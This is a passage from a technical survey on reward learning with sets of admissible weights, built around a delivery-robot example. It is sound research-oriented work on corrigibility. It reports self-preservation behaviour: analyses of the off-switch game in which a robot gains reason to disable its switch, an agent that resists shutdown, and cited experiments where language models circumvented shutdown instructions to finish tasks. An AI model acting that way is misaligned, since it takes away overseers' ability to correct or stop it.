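A bound of 4 is twice the true ratio, yet it removes more than three quarters of the loss. Going from a bound of 3 to the exact ratio reduces the loss by only 0.0075. Near the true ratio, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the last bit of precision barely reduces it. If that precision still takes effort to obtain, it is best to stop before the weights are exact.

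Salo and Hämäläinen present this as a conceptual framework, not a procedure. An analyst would need probability distributions for the true weights and for the user's errors, which would take inordinate effort to obtain. The model also assumes that the user is neutral about risk. The practical advice is to continue only while the expected improvement in the decision is worth at least the effort of getting it.

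This advice depends on the stakes. When a government decides where to build a large facility, a few more days of interviews add almost nothing to the cost of the project. For the robot, exact weights matter little for one delivery but more over a hundred.

The precision needed also depends on the options. Even vague statements may eliminate most of them when there are many. If there are only a few similar options, wide ranges will probably eliminate none. For that case, Salo and Hämäläinen suggest starting with narrower ranges, even though the user is less sure of them.

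### When small changes in weights matter

The loss in that model is small because nearby weights lead to nearby options, but trained systems can behave less smoothly. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, take an already trained robot policy and adjust the paths it proposes before the robot follows them. One way to do this is to push each path in the direction that most reduces a weighted sum of costs. Jia and How instead rank the costs by priority and choose each push so that, to a first approximation, it never increases a higher-priority cost.

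In one simulation, a robot arm had to move a rod between six obstacles along a requested route. Jia and How fixed the weight on following the route and varied the weight on avoiding obstacles from 0.001 to 1,000. Of the values they tried, only a weight of 1 gave a 100% success rate. With much smaller weights the rod hit obstacles, and with much larger ones it avoided the gaps it was supposed to pass through.

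| Method | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Weight of 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| Weight of 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |
| Priority order | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

The best of the three weights is 1 at the smallest step size and 0.1 at the largest, although the task and the user's wishes are the same. Asking the user more careful questions would not have revealed this, because the weight that works depends partly on the algorithm. Changing the discount factor had a similar effect in the food and water experiments described earlier.

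In a simpler task with walls, a lawn and a goal, weights of 30 on avoiding walls and 3 on avoiding the lawn produced safe paths. When the lawn's weight rose to 10, the path went more than a centimetre into a wall in 189 of 200 runs. Both settings satisfy the constraint "walls count at least three times as much as the lawn", so a designer who knew only that constraint could not tell whether the robot would be safe or would nearly always hit a wall.

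Jia and How's main test had 60 simulated deliveries to front doors. The robot was supposed to stay off lawns unless that meant crossing a kerb it couldn't climb. On average, it drove 9.24 metres on grass per delivery with no guidance, 6.34 to 6.84 metres with the three best weighted sums, and 2.60 metres with the priority order. It also completed 56 deliveries with the priority order, compared with about 50 or 51 with the weighted sums, although it drove about nine metres further per trip. The researchers attribute the weighted sums' worse results to the varying length of the routes. A long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the right priority on one trip may not keep it on another.

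For this problem, the designer may need a different kind of objective rather than a more precise weight. In a separate set of manipulation tasks, where the costs varied less between trials, one well-tuned weight did as well as the priority order.

### Training on weights that later change

A designer who trains a system on one set of weights may find it hard to change them afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this mathematically. The model describes a standard way to train language models on human feedback, which raises the reward of the system's outputs while penalising departures from its original behaviour. If p₀(x) is the original probability of output x, the trained system produces it with a probability proportional to

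p₀(x) · e^(w·φ(x)/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A small λ concentrates the system on whatever scores best under the training weights w.

Suppose a system originally proposes routes A, B and C equally often, and a designer trains it on the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) with λ = 0.02. After training, it proposes C 99.3% of the time and B about once in 150 proposals. If the user turns out to care only about safety, the average value of its proposals is 0.70. A system that had kept all three routes available and chosen after learning the weights would get 1.00.

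Gans proves that whenever the weights might change to ones that favour a different output, a system that chooses its output after any change does better on average, provided λ is small enough. The comparison favours that system because it assumes that the system always finds the best output and that the search uses no resources.

Prediction can suffer in a similar way. A model might estimate the risk on a road as either 30% or 70%, for a user who takes a detour when the estimate is above 60%. Training that weights some errors more heavily can reduce how much the model gains from telling the two cases apart. If its estimates move to 45% and 55%, the user never takes the detour. Lowering the threshold cannot fully fix this, because each new estimate covers a mix of roads that the old estimates separated. Gans derives the effect from an assumption about how the weighting changes the incentive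 to learn, and notes that some common choices of weights may violate this assumption.

Two other results limit the argument. If the objective is fixed and the reward measures it correctly, training on that reward improves the outputs. If people find it tiring to apply their preferences to detailed predictions, building those preferences into the system can be better, even though it discards information. Gans cites radiologists who overrode accurate AI estimates with worse judgments of their own.

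This is an argument for delaying the choice of exact weights, since the more flexible system still uses them once they are available. A designer who has only loose constraints during training can do this by keeping the outputs that are best under different admissible weights.

### Picking any reward that fits

Many reward-learning methods return whichever reward function they happen to find among those that fit the evidence. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask how much worse this can be than choosing the answer whose worst-case error is smallest.

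In their example, a simulated person, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of item on a three-lane road. The program receives six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single trajectories. It must estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the rewards that fit the feedback allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02.

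The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could give an estimate of 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of 1.64. This is one small example with exact feedback, but whenever the error is an ordinary distance, the worst error from an arbitrary point in the set is at most twice the worst error from the best central point, because no two points in the set are further apart than that.

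There is no such limit when choosing a policy. Suppose all we know is that a certain policy is optimal. A reward that gives every policy the same value also fits this evidence, and a planner that used it could pick the worst policy. Following the policy known to be optimal instead would lose nothing.

The robot's case lies in between. If it picks admissible weights that favour C, it will take C and its loss can reach 0.30, whereas the loss from B is at most 0.10. Using an arbitrary weight vector from the triangle can therefore triple the worst loss. Without exact weights, the robot is safer planning for the whole set than picking one member and ignoring the rest.

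### Where the boundaries lie

The size of the admissible set is a poor guide to how much more precision a decision needs. If the robot's user added that safety counts at least twice as much as speed, 48% of the triangle would remain, but B would be the best option throughout that region, so more questions could not improve the choice. A much smaller set can leave the choice open. For example, a user might give speed "60 to 65" points in the swing weighting interview, which is a narrow range, but B and C tie at 64.

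Even so, the most that B can lose within that range is 0.003. The possible loss depends on how far the set extends past the boundary and how quickly the options' values separate there. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two possible rewards. Under one, the first action is best and is worth 1. Under the other, the second action is worth 1 and the first is worth 1 − Δ. The best action depends on which reward is correct, but if Δ is small, the robot can take the first action and lose almost nothing.

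More options can reduce the precision needed, even though they add boundaries. Suppose the robot can also take route D, which scores 0.5 for speed, 0.95 for safety and 0.55 for quietness. B, C and D are now each best in some part of the triangle, so the user's two statements leave three candidates instead of two. But D never falls more than 0.05 short of the best route, so adding D halves the smallest worst-case loss the robot can achieve without randomising.

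This only works if the options stay close across the whole admissible set. A designer who looked only at the swing weights, where B and C are nearly tied, might conclude that the choice hardly matters, although C can lose 0.30 elsewhere in the triangle. Checking the corners is enough to find this gap for three known routes, but for a trained policy the designer may have to train or run the system under many weights to find where its behaviour changes.

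## Whether a set of reward functions makes a system easier to correct

A designer who discovers a bad choice after the robot is running needs to be able to stop it. A robot with exact weights may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't deliver anything once it is off. Some researchers argue that a robot unsure of its objective would ask first, wait for the answer and accept being switched off, since the person at the switch may know something about the objective that it doesn't. Giving the robot a set of admissible reward functions is one way to make it unsure, so it might make the robot safer as well as sparing the user some questions.

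### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests this argument on a small model. A robot is considering one action, whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once (worth U), switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person.

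A person who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

The first term is the gain over switching itself off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Both are positive if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. It then has an incentive to keep its off switch, even if it is nearly sure the action is good.

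The robot's uncertainty matters because the robot can learn from the person's decision whether U is positive. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would amount to choosing randomly between acting and stopping, which on average could never be better than the better of the two.

People do make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

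Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person lets the robot go ahead, and π′ is how fast that chance rises with U. A correction means the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the person is better at telling good actions from bad.

### The game with a set of rewards

The delivery robot can play the same game without probabilities. It is about to cut across a neighbour's lawn, which scores +6 on speed and −4 on care for the lawn compared with stopping. The user has said only that the weights on speed (w₁) and care (w₂) are non-negative and sum to 1. The shortcut is worth 6w₁ − 4w₂, which could be anything from −4 to +6. Stopping is worth 0, and asking the user, who knows the answer, lowers the score by 1.

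| Choice | Value if the shortcut is worth −4 | Value if it is worth +6 | Largest regret | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −4 | 6 | 4 | −4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ask | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

A robot using minimax regret asks, because it then always does the right thing and loses only the penalty for asking. A robot using maximin stops, because stopping guarantees 0 and asking guarantees only −1. Stopping protects the lawn, but it also means the robot won't deliver much.

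Averaging over the set gives a third answer. If every value from −4 to +6 is equally likely, Δ is the smaller of 0.6 × 3 and 0.4 × 2, which is 0.8. This is less than the reward the robot loses by asking, so a robot that maximises expected value crosses the lawn without asking.

If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected regret of asking is 4e + 1 when the shortcut is worth −4 and 6e + 1 when it is worth +6. The larger of these is below 4, the regret of acting, only if e is below one half. If the robot can choose at random, the user has to be more reliable. Crossing with probability 0.6 and stopping otherwise limits the robot's expected regret to 2.4, and always asking does better than this only if e is below about 0.23.

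### What happens as the set shrinks

The main objection is that the robot loses its reason to ask as it learns. Suppose the user says that speed counts at least as much as the lawn. The shortcut is now worth between +1 and +6, so acting has no regret under any remaining weights, and the robot crosses without asking. If the user sometimes errs, leaving the decision to them can only lose value, which gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their game, where a robot that is certain of U does best by waiting only if the person never makes a mistake.

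The robot stops asking before it has ruled out harm. Once it has established that the weight on speed is above 0.3, the shortcut can't be worth less than −1, and acting has less regret than asking. It will then cross the lawn even though the user might prefer it to stop. It will do the same if the right reward function was never in the set.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the off-switch game as one of incomplete information, in which Nature first draws the value of the action. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version represents an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility, and that the robot never learns from the person's preferences. In their own version, the person first sends the robot a list of comparisons between options. The robot uses these to estimate the person's utility function, then acts, does nothing or defers to the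 person.

| | The person always picks the better option | The person sometimes picks the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is certain | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| The robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the amounts of uncertainty and error |

If communication carries any penalty, the tie in the first cell disappears, and a robot that is certain of the utility function never defers, even to a perfect judge. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, in which a robot that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred. This counts against replacing the user's statements with a single choice of weights, such as the centroid weights, because discarding the other weights that fit those statements also removes the robot's reason to ask.

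Their result for incomplete preferences is weaker. A person who is forced to choose between incomparable options looks error-prone, so a robot that is certain of their preferences never defers to them. If the person can say that two options are incomparable, and otherwise makes no mistakes, no other choice dominates deferring. But the robot still might not defer. In the lawn example, neither asking nor acting dominates the other, so the robot needs a rule such as minimax regret to choose between them.

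The proofs also assume that the robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, that it knows how error-prone the person is, and that both have the same beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues accept that the guarantees can fail when those beliefs differ. For example, a person who wrongly thinks the lawn is a car park might try to stop the robot, and a better-informed robot could have grounds to ignore them.

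### Keeping some questions open

One reply is to keep certain trade-offs permanently open. The designer could have the robot treat each answer about lawns as permission for one trip and never use it to shrink the set. The robot would then always have a reason to ask, but over 100 trips the questions would reduce the total reward by 100, with no benefit if the user would have said yes every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were more uncertain than their evidence justified. These robots had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

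On the view that the set itself is the objective, some trade-offs stay open because the user has no preference about them. The user then can't answer the robot's questions about those trade-offs. A user who replies at random is no more useful to the robot than one with an error rate of one half, the point at which asking is no longer better than acting. A gap in the user's preferences therefore keeps the set from shrinking but gives the robot no reason to consult the user.

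The robot may also be able to learn the answer elsewhere. If it could work out the user's view from old messages for a penalty of 0.5, a robot using minimax regret would do this instead of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an important limitation of their model, because a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

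### Putting the instruction first

Another reply is to make obeying a shutdown instruction a separate requirement. Benavoli and colleagues first try adding a bonus for obedience to the reward. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If the possible values of a task run from −4 to +6, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but the robot could gain up to 1,000 by disobeying over a hundred tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would then be worth infinity and the robot couldn't choose between them.

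One proposed solution is a lexicographic order, in which the robot compares options on obedience first and uses the task reward only to break ties. A weighted sum can't express this strict priority. The priority doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain about the user's weights, so the robot would still stop when told to after learning them exactly. A designer could combine this order with a set of weights for the task.

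Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this priority in by hand, because a system can easily learn it wrongly from examples. If the training data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the system learns to prefer whichever outcome was more common. They also cite experiments in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction so they could finish a task. Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist shutdown.

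Strict priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that puts "do not kill" first could never drive, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to prioritize strictly because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare a safe state for afterwards, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They leave open how to implement strict priorities in a trained system.

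### No preference about when to shut down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes removing the agent's interest in how long it runs. The agent can prefer one run to another only if both last equally long.

The gap in the preferences of Thornley's agent doesn't come from uncertainty about the reward. The agent may be certain of its goal, even if that goal is a wrong one such as making paperclips, and it doesn't expect to learn anything from the person at the switch. Its gap is also larger than the delivery robot's gap between routes B and C. The robot's gap closes once C gains 0.30 on every feature, but no improvement is large enough to make Thornley's agent prefer a long run to a short one.

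The proposal responds to an earlier theorem by Thornley. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six of the theorem's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive and that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, many agents would prevent their own shutdown because they expect to achieve more by staying on. The theorem also requires complete preferences, a requirement the new proposal drops.

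Thornley counts an agent as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that such an agent still wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because real choices only change the odds of an early or late shutdown.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
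| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists. But resisting leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip at every run length and otherwise only changes the odds of each length, and Thornley's agent has no preference between lengths. Thornley compares this to a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. Someone with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley proves that an agent following the same principle never resists when resisting makes it worse off for at least one run length and better off for none.

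Unanimity over a set of reward functions would not be enough to stop the agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose each function in the set counts paperclips and adds some bonus k for a late shutdown, where k can be any positive or negative number. The set leaves short and long runs unranked, as Thornley wants. But allowing shutdown has the higher average reward only when k is below −0.75, so the set also leaves allowing and resisting unranked, and the agent might do either. The principle about bribes rules out resisting.

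Thornley's guarantee doesn't cover cases where resisting shutdown doesn't hurt the agent's performance on its task, or improves it. For example, an agent might move itself to a faster server, where it works better for as long as it runs and is also harder to switch off. Thornley answers the money-pump objection by having the agent make a plan and stick to it.

### Training agents to be neutral

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that makes no random choices, so standard training gives an agent no reason to vary the length of its runs. Thornley's method puts the agent through a series of runs that look identical, without letting it remember the lengths it chose before. The reward for collecting a coin worth c is

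λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has made three long runs and one short one gets 0.9 times the usual reward for another long run and about 1.11 times for a short one. Because the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose at random.

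*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reported the first tests, which used simple agents that collected coins in small grids. The agents learned both to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively within each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, extended the method to neural networks and language models.

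In new grids, the networks scored about 0.75 for randomness, on a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). Conventionally trained networks scored 0. The more random networks also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, while the conventional ones collected 64% to 67%. The researchers suspect that random choices kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

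A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested whether two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would accept lower scores to change the odds of shutdown. This was harder than their training, which had only offered choices between definite run lengths. In one prompt, a model drafts a speech, with a 60% chance of an early shutdown and a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late shutdown and a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but both scores then fall by one point. The trade raises the average score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximises its average score would make it, and a neutral one would not.

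| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts where paying was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The models had clearly learned something beyond the training task, but they would still give something up to influence shutdown about a quarter of the time if they chose options according to the probabilities they assigned them. A neutral agent should never do this. When influencing shutdown also improved the work, a neutral agent should have chosen to do it. Qwen did, but Llama had become reluctant, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown instead of ignoring run length. The models were also choosing from labelled options in a prompt and did not face a real shutdown. The researchers plan to test larger agents on real computer tasks, and to check whether neutrality is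 easier to instil than good goals, as Thornley expects.

### Minimax regret as a training objective

In the lawn example, the robot asked because it followed minimax regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies the effect of using this rule in training. An agent can learn the wrong goal if the right one nearly always leads to the same behaviour during training. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner falls at most 0.001 short of the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ordinary training may never correct it. Its regret in one of the unusual mazes can be as high as 1, so an adversary that selects mazes for high regret would keep choosing those. The paper proves that a policy whose largest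 regret is within ε of the minimum falls at most ε short of the best score on any mix of the available mazes.

In experiments with three kinds of maze, ordinary training taught the right goal in two kinds only when about 10% of the training mazes were unusual, and in the third when about 1% were. In the kind where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The strongest method, which calculated the best possible score for each maze exactly, still succeeded when only one maze in 100,000 was unusual. But exact calculation is rarely possible. When the same method had to estimate the best score from earlier attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex kind of maze, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests.

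The uncertainty in these experiments is about which maze the mouse will face, not about the weights. The researchers assume that the reward correctly favours the cheese in every maze, including unusual ones, so the mouse would gain nothing by asking a human about the reward. Testing the rule on an admissible set would require the adversary to choose the weights as well as the maze, and the program would need a reliable estimate of the best achievable value under each choice of weights.

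## What happens when the right reward function is not in the set

The maze experiments assumed that the reward was correct. The delivery robot's guarantees need a similar assumption, because B is guaranteed to lose at most 0.10 only if the user's true weights lie in the admissible triangle. If they lie outside it, whether a set of weights still protects the user better than a single vector depends on what went wrong.

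### A missing feature

Suppose the user also wants the robot to stay out of a neighbour's garden, but nobody listed this as a feature. Its true weight is 0.3, and the other three weights shrink to 0.7 times their original size so that the total is still 1. B cuts through the garden and scores 0 on this feature, while C stays out and scores 1.

| Original weights | B | C | B's true regret | Regret the robot calculated |
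|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.448 | 0.790 | 0.342 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.455 | 0.825 | 0.370 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.090 | 0 |

B can lose almost four times the promised maximum, and C is now better than B throughout the triangle. Loosening the user's statements would not address the cause, which is that the original three features don't include gardens. Dropping both statements would make minimax regret select C, but only by luck. Adding gardens as a feature helps, even with a vague weight. If the designer says only that gardens have a weight between 0 and 0.3, the maximum regret is 0.37 for B and 0.30 for C, so the robot takes C.

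Designers should expect the set to sometimes omit the right reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee and write down everything that matters. People who draft contracts sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill them later.

Leaving something a person values out of a system's objective does more harm when the system optimises hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of a world with limited resources, and a system whose objective includes only some of those attributes. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use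 the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If all four start at 5 and cannot fall below 0, a system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement raises both to 7.07 and cuts the other two to 0. The sum of those two rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

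The theorem covers any continuous objective that increases with every listed attribute, so the exact weights don't matter. Minimax regret over a range of positive weights is such an objective, and it protects the omitted attributes no more than a single weight vector does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the damage has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. Diminishing returns can create this situation. If attributes trade off at constant rates everywhere, the first condition fails, because the system can keep exchanging one attribute for another without necessarily making the person worse off.

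One remedy is for the system to hold every omitted attribute fixed. Any gain on its objective is then a real gain, but the system would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown list of things. Another remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, so the person's safest choice is to switch it off at once. But if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee steady improvement by always listing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, provided the person knows how much each attribute matters at every step and the system doesn't interfere with the revisions.

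Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed objective safe. They study objectives that judge only outcomes and systems that know their environment well. The designer has to identify safe outcomes, and because any one of them may be unreachable, the objective must list many. For an agent that maintains an energy company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

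In this model, the danger comes from the system's competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller just falls over, but a superintelligent one pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective containing little information can be useful if the system optimises it weakly enough. They leave open the question of when updating the objective along the way would prevent a catastrophe.

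The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension lets similar outcomes share a value but still treats different groups of outcomes as independent. If the user's preferences were a weighted sum of four known features, a few comparisons would reveal a lot about every route, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem is most relevant to preferences that no short list of features can capture.

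A robot with a missing feature can also learn the wrong thing from a correct answer. Suppose the user cares only about safety and gardens, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and prefers C to B because of the garden. The robot has no feature for gardens, so it can explain this choice only by C's speed. It concludes that speed has a weight of at least a third, although the user gives it none, and it will take unnecessary risks on later trips without gardens.

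*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the same mistake in a robot arm. A person pushes the arm away from her body, but the arm has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the arm wrongly learns to stay closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the arm assumes that one of its hypotheses is right and only estimates which one. The paper proposes that robots learn less from a correction when their features explain it poorly.

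This works only if the poor fit is detectable. In the experiments in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot generally had low confidence in all its hypotheses when the relevant feature was missing from them. But when people taught it to keep away from their bodies and a laptop was nearby, it learned to avoid the laptop, and more demonstrations made it more confident.

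### A listed feature that nobody considered

The designer may have listed gardens but tested the robot only in a city centre that had none. The weight on gardens then stayed at 0 because nothing ever prompted anyone to change it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot treat such weights as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind. If the designer wrote the weights w̃ and the true weights are w, they assume that

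P(w̃ | w) ∝ e^(β w·μ̃)

where μ̃ is the list of average feature totals that w̃ produces in the test situation, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. If no available behaviour in the tests involves a garden, the garden total is the same whatever the designer writes. The written weights then provide no evidence about the weight on gardens, which stays as uncertain as it was beforehand.

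Suppose the designer wrote the earlier swing weights, with 0 for gardens. A robot that treats these weights as exact chooses B, which is ahead by 0.011. If the robot instead keeps the ratios between the other weights but allows any weight on gardens up to 0.3, the maximum regret is 0.292 for B and 0.011 for C, so minimax regret selects C. In this case the set protects the user much better than the single vector.

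In the paper's main example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and a robot that follows her reward literally may drive through it. A robot using inverse reward design infers that she might have meant to penalise lava, since a penalty would have changed nothing on the maps she designed the reward for, so it drives around the lava.

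Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the cells were lava. Their robot, which used inverse reward design, entered lava less often than the literal robot, even when it had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements of the terrain. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward used the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design did worse because Alice's reward was no longer a linear function of the raw measurements, so it was harder to find weights that explained the behaviour her reward produced. Raw measurements can therefore sometimes make up for a missing feature, but this works better when the designer bases the reward on them directly.

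The robot planned for the worst weights in a sample from its distribution, so its behaviour, like maximin's, depended on where zero was set on each scale. Setting zero at the average feature totals on the training maps worked best in the tests.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the program ask questions instead. In their example, Alice has an assistant that books flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, which is the best one on the list. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later books one.

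Her final weights show only which flight was best. To learn more, the program asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stops. The first would choose a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but if she picks the second reward function, the program learns how she feels about flying overnight. The program can also fix most of the weights and ask her to set one or a few of the others. It chooses questions by how much information it expects to gain from her answers.

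In simulations with 20 features, simulated users repeatedly chose a reward function from a small random set. After as few as five of these questions, the method led to less regret in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design. Well-chosen sets worked even better and often recovered the true reward. But the simulated users followed the program's own model of how people answer, and Mindermann and colleagues did not test real designers. Their method also can't learn a weight for something absent from the training situation, so Alice would still have to include some lava there.

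Demonstrations leave similar gaps. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models each feature's influence on a demonstration as its weight multiplied by the attention the person gave it. When attention is zero, every weight for that feature fits the demonstration equally well. The robot compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations that do or don't optimise it. It then asks the person for new demonstrations in which they pay attention to the neglected features. In simulation and in a user study, this method recovered the reward better than making random requests or passively collecting more demonstrations.

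The robot still needs a way to choose which features to ask about, and *Asking Smarter Questions* uses a language model for this. If the model wrongly classified gardens as irrelevant, the robot would be almost as badly off as if nobody had listed them.

### Trade-offs that are not linear

Even if the list of features is complete, the reward function may combine them in the wrong way. Suppose the user wants a safety score of at least 0.6 and, above that level, cares only about speed. The user has four equally quiet routes to choose from.

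| Route | Speed | Safety | Safety, capped at 0.6 and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| H | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |

The user prefers F to E because F is safe enough, and G to H because both are safe enough and G is faster. With the original scores, preferring F requires w₂ > w₁ and preferring G requires w₁ > w₂, so no weight vector can express both preferences. If the robot records each answer as "at least as good", only weights with w₁ = w₂ remain, and the robot would be certain of an exchange rate between speed and safety that the user doesn't have.

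Capping the safety score fixes this. With weights of 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on capped safety, F beats E by 0.70 to 0.63, and G beats H by 0.80 to 0.70. Under the same weights, C scores 0.90 and B scores 0.65, so B, the minimax regret choice, loses 0.25, which exceeds the maximum loss of 0.10 calculated over the original set. Equal weights on the three original features would have selected C, so in this case a crude single weight vector does better than the set.

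Mindermann and colleagues saw false certainty of this kind in their simulations. When the true reward included squares and products of features but the program assumed a linear one, it became confident and still chose badly in new situations. It did much better with the extra terms included. The reward is still linear if the designer treats each square or product as a new feature, but this turns 20 features into 230, each with a weight to learn.

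No finite weight enforces a strict priority for safety when safety scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, but rounding the scores can help. If safety scores come in steps of 0.1 and speed ranges from 0 to 1, any weight on safety more than ten times the weight on speed always puts safety first. This guarantee fails when outcomes are uncertain. A 1% chance of losing one step of safety lowers the average safety score by only 0.001, which a small gain in speed can outweigh.

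### Statements that contradict each other

When statements conflict, no weights satisfy them all, so the robot can at least detect that something is wrong. The user may have made a mistake or given a number out of habit, but a missing feature or a threshold can also cause a conflict. For example, the robot's user earlier considered adding the statement that quietness counts at least as much as safety, which would contradict the first two statements. The robot's route depends on how the analyst resolves the conflict.

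| Resolution | Weights that remain | Route chosen by minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
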